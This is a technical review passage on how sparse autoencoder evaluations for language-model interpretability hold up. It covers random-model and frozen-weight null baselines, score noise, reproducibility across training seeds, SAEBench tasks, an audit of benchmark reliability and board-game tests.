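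A description can score high and still work poorly on ordinary text, where most latents rarely fire. Suppose a latent fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and its description gives the right answer for 90% of the passages where it fires and 90% of those where it doesn't, for a score of 0.90. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the description would flag 90 of the 100 on which the latent fires and 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged passages would be correct. The rarest latents may get no score at all. On one 8-billion-parameter model, requiring ten firing examples per latent cut the number of latents that researchers could evaluate by 51%.

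The score is also a weak test of specificity, because the passages on which the latent is silent are chosen at random. If a latent fires only on cricket, the description "sport" will be right about all 50 firing passages and wrong only about the few random ones that mention another sport. The procedure also never changes anything inside the model, so it can't show whether the model uses the latent. The neurons for French text described earlier would score well in both models, although only one model depended much on its neuron.

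The score of a single latent is also unstable. To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

It is 1 if each latent always gets the same score, and near 0 if repeated scores for one latent differ as much as scores for different latents. The table gives results for a 160-million-parameter model.

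| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example passages, same corpus | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

When the passages were redrawn, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Mean detection scores were much steadier, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, including one of computer code. An evaluator can therefore put some trust in the average over a few hundred latents, but not in a list of the "most interpretable" ones from a single draw. Comparing architectures is harder because architecture explained less of the variation in scores than the choices in the table did.

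### Autoencoders trained on random models

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so whatever an autoencoder finds in its activations must come from the text or the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this as a null baseline. They trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

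- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- the model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout or everywhere except in the vectors for single tokens;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the descriptions, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, and only the control scored near chance. Detection scores were similar. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on variance explained. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower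 on interpretability than the trained ones. Fuzzing is unreliable for single latents, but this comparison uses averages and covers many layers and model sizes, so noise is unlikely to explain the results.

A likelier explanation is that a random network passes on structure that is already in its input. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

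Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features are active on the same tokens, so an autoencoder can still learn a latent that fires on the word "often", and the description "the word *often*" will be correct. Heap and colleagues showed in small simulations that random networks may also make such structure sparser, but they left open whether preserving the structure or making it sparser matters more in language models. In either case, the score can be accurate for the latent without being evidence that the language model learned something.

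A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did distinguish the trained model from the random ones. It is the entropy, as used in RankMe, of each token's share of the latent's total activation. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token, and log 8, or about 2.1, if it fires equally on eight.

| Version of the model | Interpretability score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
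| Random weights | About as high in large models | Usually lower, with no such rise |
| Random token vectors (control) | Near chance | High throughout |

Entropy would be a poor score by itself, since the control does well on it without having any meaningful latents. A high interpretability score together with high entropy is better evidence, because it means one description covers many different words. Heap and colleagues treat entropy only as a rough sign of abstractness. They also don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite earlier chess work in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained model.

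### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised either the autoencoder's encoder, which determines when latents fire, or its decoder, which holds their directions. They trained three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
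- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The encoder learns freely. Each direction may move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stays at 0.8 or above.

They wrote that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves others alone. The baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen one.

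The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 at the limit has the form

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.64 and 0.36, so training can determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. If u is a true feature of the model, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas a random direction in this 2,304-dimensional space would typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out a close match, but not a partial one for every latent.

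The table shows how the results change as the limit tightens for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the probing task.

| Autoencoder | Share of squared length free to change | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
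| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, start matched to the data | 0% | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 100% (encoder random) | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Trained autoencoders reconstruct their inputs clearly better than the frozen baselines. For JumpReLU, the trained version explained 0.85 of the variance, compared with 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.60 for the frozen encoder. Only the soft-frozen decoder came near, at 0.79.

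The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 for interpretability in the detailed results (0.87 in the summary), against 0.90 for full training. But this score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and this baseline has a fully trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is the fairer comparison, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. At least two thirds of the fully trained latents must have scored above 0.7, since their mean was 0.90 and the maximum score is 1. Each of these results comes from a single run.

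The probing results support the main claim better. The best frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

On causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder matches full training, and it loses little even when only 10% of the squared length can change. With fully frozen directions, the score drops to about 0.56. The comparison on Llama-3-8B means very little. One frozen autoencoder there explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, so it had evidently failed to train. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained version. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5.

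In one-sided tests across models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With three runs on each side, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two autoencoders are equal. It is therefore too strong to say that the fully frozen baselines match the trained autoencoders. But the gaps are small enough that a probing accuracy of 0.70, reported alone, is almost no evidence of whether the directions were learned.

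Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) found a similar split between reconstruction and interpretability in satellite data. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents, 16 of them active at a time, on vectors that describe 10-metre squares of land. On vectors from the AlphaEarth model, the learned directions left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while frozen random directions left 22%. On vectors from another model, Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

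The frozen decoder did just as well on Benson and colleagues' main measure of interpretability, which counts how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each latent can detect. Detection required an AUROC of at least 0.65, meaning that the latent ranks a pixel from the class above a pixel outside it at least 65% of the time. A coordinate of the original AlphaEarth vectors typically detected 12 groups. Trained latents were much more specific, with 88% detecting at most one group, but the figure for the frozen decoder was 89%.

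Sparsity alone produces this result. If a latent fires on a fraction p of a class's pixels and never elsewhere, its AUROC is 0.5 + p/2, so it must fire on at least 30% of the class to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all pixels. Most latents therefore detect no group, and 80% of the trained ones detected none. Without the null baseline, the evaluators could easily have attributed this specificity to the learned dictionary.

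### Training the same autoencoder twice

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, a second training run with a different random start should find them too. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so an evaluator has to pair them up before comparing the two runs. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary can assign the same partner to several latents. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 and B2, and A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a total of 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the alternative.

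In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this pairing separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. On a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, two TopK autoencoders with about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them, although both were trained on the same text in the same order. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

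The fraction of latents shared across training runs was smaller for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with the older penalty on the latents' values than for TopK autoencoders.

Unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many scored well. One that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, although its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent would appear in another run, and any single run misses many interpretable latents.

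Similarity scores need a random baseline too, because even a random direction's best match among many others has a similarity above zero. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 33,000 others typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so 0.7 is far above chance. In 64 dimensions, the best match would be nearly 0.5. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, an ICML 2026 paper, therefore compares every similarity score with the score for random dictionaries. With a small computing budget, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement on when the latents fire lagged behind.

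Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how agreement grows with data. They trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. "Same partner" in the table means that the encoder and decoder pairings both match a latent to the same latent in the reference. "Shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

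| Tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, when only 2% of the BatchTopK latents were shared. Having the same partner is a weak criterion, since one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, matched a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

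Interpretability scores showed no steady trend with more data, and some autoencoders trained on less data scored higher than the reference. Ghosh and colleagues also found that training on activations chosen to be far apart, instead of random ones, raised the score in 79% of matched comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse. Choosing training data to raise the interpretability score would thus move the autoencoder away from the activations that the model usually produces.

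### Do unstable latents matter?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, differing only in their random start, and recorded how often each latent of one run reappeared in the others. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

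The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments or punctuation. Deleting random sets of unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. This ratio was chosen to compensate for the difference in firing. Because the sets were random, the result describes typical unstable latents, not every one. In the GPT-2 dictionaries with massive activations discussed earlier, few of the 50 latents ranked most important recurred in another run.

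Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that different runs may describe the same region of activation space in different ways. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, rotating all three by 60° produces a second dictionary that spans the same plane. No direction in one dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the usual threshold finds no matches. In a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

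For GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also explained the unstable latents of other runs well. But the space they span is large, with an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of evenly scattered directions, so only agreement above that level is evidence of shared structure.

Two dictionaries that share a subspace aren't necessarily equally good descriptions either. In the three-direction example, one dictionary contains the true features and the other contains none. The subspace may be enough for removing a whole topic from a model's activations, but using a single latent as a detector requires that latent to have a specific meaning. Paulo and Belrose take a middle position, treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of the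 features the model uses.

Reproducibility passed a test that interpretability scores failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although detection scores could still be high. But a method can also give the same wrong answer every time. Principal components barely change between runs, which doesn't prove that they are a model's features. In the GPT-2 experiments, the older ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar L0 they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

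### Reporting a score beside its null

The right null depends on what the score measures, since a baseline that keeps the relevant part trained is too easy to match.

| Score | Null to report with it |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | A frozen encoder, and an autoencoder trained on the same model with random weights |
| Variance explained | A frozen decoder with the same dictionary size and L0 |
| Probing with one latent | The best latent of a frozen decoder of the same size |
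| Similarity between runs | Two random dictionaries of the same size and dimension |
| Overlap of subspaces | Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions |
| Effect of an edit | An edit of the same size in a random direction |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new autoencoder, using several seeds, and comparing the scores separately for each measure. Each baseline's score should also be reported, because quoting only the best one for each measure combines results from different baselines into a composite that nobody trained. For the Gemma autoencoder above, the probing results would be reported as follows, with three seeds per model: trained 0.721 ± 0.026, frozen decoder 0.692 ± 0.014, soft-frozen decoder 0.659 ± 0.035, frozen encoder 0.638 ± 0.013, and guessing 0.5.

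For interpretability scores, van der Ben and colleagues add the name and size of the corpus, how the examples were chosen, the number of independent draws and the model that wrote the descriptions. They suggest repeating the evaluation with new draws and treating the scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. Evaluators selecting particular latents should also check that the top group recurs at least twice as often as it would by chance.

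An autoencoder needs to be trained more than once. All 15 dictionaries in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) beat a random edit of matched size. But changing only the training seed moved their scores on a causal test by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a single run could have made the same design look strong or mediocre.

To measure agreement between runs, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports the average similarity of paired directions alongside the same average for two random dictionaries, as well as the correlation between the paired latents' activations. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also counting the pairs in which deleting either latent has a similar effect on the model's output. This count is the most relevant measure for anyone who plans to edit a model through its latents, because similar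 directions can have different effects.

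## Benchmark tasks for sparse autoencoders and how far their scores can be trusted

Partly random autoencoders can come close to trained ones on interpretability scores, so researchers also test whether the latents are useful for tasks such as classifying texts, removing a bias from a classifier or changing one fact that a language model gives about Paris. Scores on these tasks are closer to what people want from an autoencoder than reconstruction error is, but they are still proxies because each covers only a few concepts for which labels were available.

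### SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard collection of such tasks. It has eight scores in four groups.

| Ability | Scores |
|---|---|
| Detecting concepts | Sparse probing, absorption |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
| Keeping concepts apart (disentanglement) | Spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), RAVEL, unlearning |

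The unlearning task takes latents that activate on texts about dangerous biology and sets them to negative values. It then tests whether the language model gets worse at biology questions but not at other subjects.

Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to score more than 200 autoencoders. They trained seven designs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

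The Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK at the same L0, so someone choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected it. But among the largest dictionaries, it scored best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, at least in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200.

Matryoshka's advantage grew with dictionary size. As the number of latents rose from 4,000 to 65,000, absorption got worse and SCR fell in most designs, while Matryoshka's SCR generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting harms the ordinary designs, while the smallest of Matryoshka's nested dictionaries has to keep some broad latents.

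Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts poorly. The best sparsity also differed between disentanglement scores, since TPP and RAVEL were highest at an L0 above 400 and SCR was not. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise testing every design at several L0 values and advise against averaging the scores into one number.

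### How four of the scores work

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. For each text, the evaluator averages every latent's value over the tokens. They then pick the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, train a linear classifier on those k values, and measure its accuracy on new texts. For example, if one latent fires throughout French text and hardly anywhere else, a probe with k = 1 will identify French almost perfectly. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and sets the classifier's regularization strength by cross-validation.

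**TPP** tests whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves related concepts alone. The evaluator trains a separate linear probe on the model's activations for each of several classes, such as five professions. For each class, the evaluator then ranks the latents by

effect = (d · p)(ā₁ − ā₀)

where d is the latent's direction, p holds the probe's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the latent's average values on texts inside and outside the class. A latent that fires equally on both gets zero, however well its direction matches the probe. The evaluator sets the top N latents to zero and computes

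TPP = average fall in the accuracy of the matching probe − average fall in the accuracy of the others

If deleting the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the result for that class is 0.18.

**SCR** tests whether deleting latents can remove a bias. The evaluator trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The evaluator finds the N latents with the largest effect on a separate gender probe, deletes them, and tests the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated:

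SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65% to 80% and an unbiased classifier gets 95%, the score is 0.5.

**RAVEL** tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. The evaluator runs "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the autoencoder and replaces some of Paris's latent values with Tokyo's. A trained mask selects which values to replace. The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds (cause) and how often other facts stay the same (isolation). As with the causal-editing score discussed earlier, an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. A supervised method that also learns its own directions reached 0.87.

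### Five requirements for a score

In May 2026, Chanin audited sparse probing, sae-probes, TPP, SCR, RAVEL and automated interpretability against five requirements:

1. The score rises with the true quality of the dictionary, wherever that is known.
2. It rises during training.
3. It hardly changes when the evaluator repeats the test with another random seed.
4. It differs more between autoencoders than between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run.
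5. It ranks autoencoders in the same order when a minor setting changes, such as the number of latents deleted.

No single set of autoencoders can be used for all three tests, so Chanin scored one public autoencoder repeatedly to measure noise, followed other autoencoders through training, and compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin ran the noise test mentioned earlier on a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, using five evaluation seeds. The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two single runs must be for the difference to be credible at the 95% level.

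| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
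| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column follows from the standard deviation. If one run of a score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation σ√2. With σ known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But five runs give only a rough estimate s, so the multiplier has to come from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.78 instead of 1.96:

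smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose a new autoencoder scores 0.200 on SCR with 10 latents deleted and an old one scores 0.175. The threshold is 3.93s = 3.93 × 0.008 = 0.031, so the gap of 0.025 could easily be noise. Averaging several runs of each autoencoder lowers the threshold to about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (Chanin prints 1.6s and 1.0s, but these figures leave out the √2 in the paper's formula.) With three runs each and the same s, the threshold would be about 0.018, and the gap would exceed it.

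RAVEL averages two scores with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, yet the average has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The errors in the two scores must almost cancel, which would happen if some trained masks edit more aggressively than others, raising one score and lowering the other by about the same amount. A paper that reports only the success of its edits is therefore using a much noisier number than the average.

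The thresholds don't transfer well between autoencoders. For SCR with 500 deletions, the standard deviation was 0.007 on an autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2. The thresholds also cover only noise from the evaluation, and retraining the autoencoder adds more.

### TPP and SCR during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens, with an L0 of 50 or 100, and scored each at 28 checkpoints. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL all improved during training.

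TPP improved during training in all four runs when the evaluator deleted 10 latents, but fell in all four when it deleted 50 or more. SCR also fell in all four runs with 50 or more deletions. In the two BatchTopK runs, SCR fell even with the usual 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A developer relying on SCR could conclude that most of the training had been harmful.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two scores and found, in a similar check, that they rose on average during training. But those runs lasted only about 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value in the first 20 million. Chanin left out the first 100 million tokens when fitting the trends, so the two findings can both be right if the scores rise quickly and then decline. Because of this possible early rise, the later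 decline doesn't establish Chanin's suggestion that an untrained autoencoder would beat a trained one at 500 deletions.

A falling score may also be accurate. Absorption lets an autoencoder use fewer latents without increasing its reconstruction error, so a long training run could in principle make the latents for a concept less complete while reconstruction improves. Only a test with known features can determine whether the score is misleading or the dictionary has become worse.

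### Similar autoencoders

The four autoencoders in that experiment were very different, and some scores separated them well. The spread between autoencoders on sae-probes was five to seven times the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 1.8 for automated interpretability and 14 for reconstruction error.

Developers more often compare small changes to a single design. Chanin therefore trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three training seeds per version. The table splits the variance of each score into the parts due to the version, the training seed, and the checkpoint.

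| Score | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

If a score were pure noise, the version of the autoencoder would almost never explain more than 20% of its variation. Only seven of the 34 scores Chanin examined passed that mark. Four came from SAEBench's basic reconstruction measurements, and the other three were RAVEL and sae-probes with one and with five latents. Even on sae-probes, about three quarters of the variation had nothing to do with the version, so a developer who trains each version once could easily pick the wrong one.

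Ordinary sparse probing with one latent is especially likely to mislead. Most of the variation in its scores came from the training seed, which repeating the evaluation on the same autoencoder would never reveal.

The average rank correlation between the scores also fell, from 0.44 on the four very different autoencoders to 0.08 on the four similar ones. The four Matryoshka versions may be about equally good, though nobody can check this on a real language model. If they are, a score that fails to separate them is correct.

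### Scores against known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic activations with more of the structure that language is thought to have. The data has 16,384 features, each a known direction in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 are active at a time. The most common features are active hundreds of times as often as the rarest. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The generator makes some features tend to occur together by drawing correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activating each feature whose number passes a threshold.

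Two measurements compare an autoencoder's latents with the true features. Direction match is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features when they are paired one to one. Firing match is the average F1 score when each latent is used as a detector for the feature closest to its direction.

The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders are probably also too small to hold every feature. Matryoshka did best on both measurements despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor matches. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its matches got worse, evidently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error.

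For the audit, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data, covering five designs at seven values of L0 each, and wrote synthetic versions of three of the tasks. The sparse-probing tasks involve predicting whether a particular feature is active, such as feature 1,347, or whether either of two features is. The table gives rank correlations with the ground truth as the number of latents increases.

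| Score | Latents used | Direction match | Firing match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.46 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | 0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

Sparse probing scores correlate fairly well with direction match, but they saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

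TPP with 10 deletions doesn't correlate with direction match and correlates negatively with firing match. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on features too rare for the dictionary to cover, where TPP scores should not have correlated with quality. The correlation with direction match was higher there, at 0.42. In SAEBench, autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights had already scored higher on TPP than autoencoders trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the two aren't comparable, because probes on the random model are less accurate.

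SCR correlates with direction match at 0.65 with 10 deletions but at −0.64 with 500, so with 500 deletions a better dictionary tends to score worse. Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose latents were the first 4,096 true features and fired exactly when they should. With 10 deletions, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, probably because the unwanted concept in these tasks consists of one or two features. A perfect dictionary needs only one or two deletions to remove it, and the other deletions may destroy features that the classifier could have used.

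The result for 500 deletions is weaker evidence against SAEBench than it looks, because 500 latents are 12% of this dictionary but under 1% of one with 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues also base their main results on 20 deletions and consider 500 too many for a person to inspect. But the correlation was already −0.31 at 50 deletions.

Even with 10 deletions, SCR is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In a test that included the perfect dictionary and some damaged ones, raising the probe's training batch size from 16 to 64 cut the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54. On three altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each version had only five trained autoencoders, and unrelated rankings of five items typically have a correlation of around 0.5 in either direction, so chance could explain some of this range, which Chanin treats as a serious failure.

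### Encoder scores and decoder scores

Chanin's most practical test used a public Gemma autoencoder and two damaged copies. One copy kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so every latent still fired at the right time but added the wrong direction. The other had random weights and the same L0 as the original. Chanin ran a reduced version of the benchmark, so the scores differ somewhat from those in the noise test.

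| Score | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first three scores depend only on when latents fire, so they can't detect a completely scrambled decoder. TPP, SCR and RAVEL readily detect it. RAVEL falls below 0.5, the score for doing nothing, probably because the test replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's output, so a broken decoder also damages facts that the test should leave unchanged.

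Chanin concludes that sae-probes is the most reliable of the scores and that nobody should use TPP or SCR to compare autoencoders. The evidence supports this well for concept detection. sae-probes has very little noise, improves during training and separates different designs, and similar scores on synthetic data match the ground truth reasonably well. Its main weakness is that it barely separates variants of one design. A frozen decoder came close to a trained one on single-latent probing, so a high score is weak evidence that the decoder learned its directions.

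Someone who plans to edit a model through its latents needs a score that depends on the decoder. RAVEL is the best candidate because its scores are steady and improve during training. But it requires a language model that knows facts about cities, so Chanin could not test it on synthetic data, and its agreement with the truth is unknown. The same is true of automated interpretability, which needs real text.

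### Board games

Models trained on board games offer a middle ground, because they are real models and many of the things they must track are known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models from earlier studies, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. The lists never show the board, but the models infer its state well enough to predict legal moves.

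The researchers defined 768 properties for chess, one for each kind of piece on each square, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Coverage is the average F1 score across these properties, using the single latent that best detects each one. Board reconstruction can use several latents for each property. On 1,000 games, the evaluator lists the latents for each property that are correct at least 95% of the time when they fire. On 1,000 other games, it predicts that a property holds whenever any latent on its list fires, and compares the predicted board with the real one.

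| Source of the prediction | Chess: coverage | Chess: board | Othello: coverage | Othello: board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results from a large collection of autoencoders. Unlike automated interpretability scores, both scores clearly separate the trained model from the random one. The difference between coverage and board reconstruction also explains much of why the autoencoders do poorly compared with probes. Most of the board can be recovered from the latents, but covering one property takes many narrow latents.

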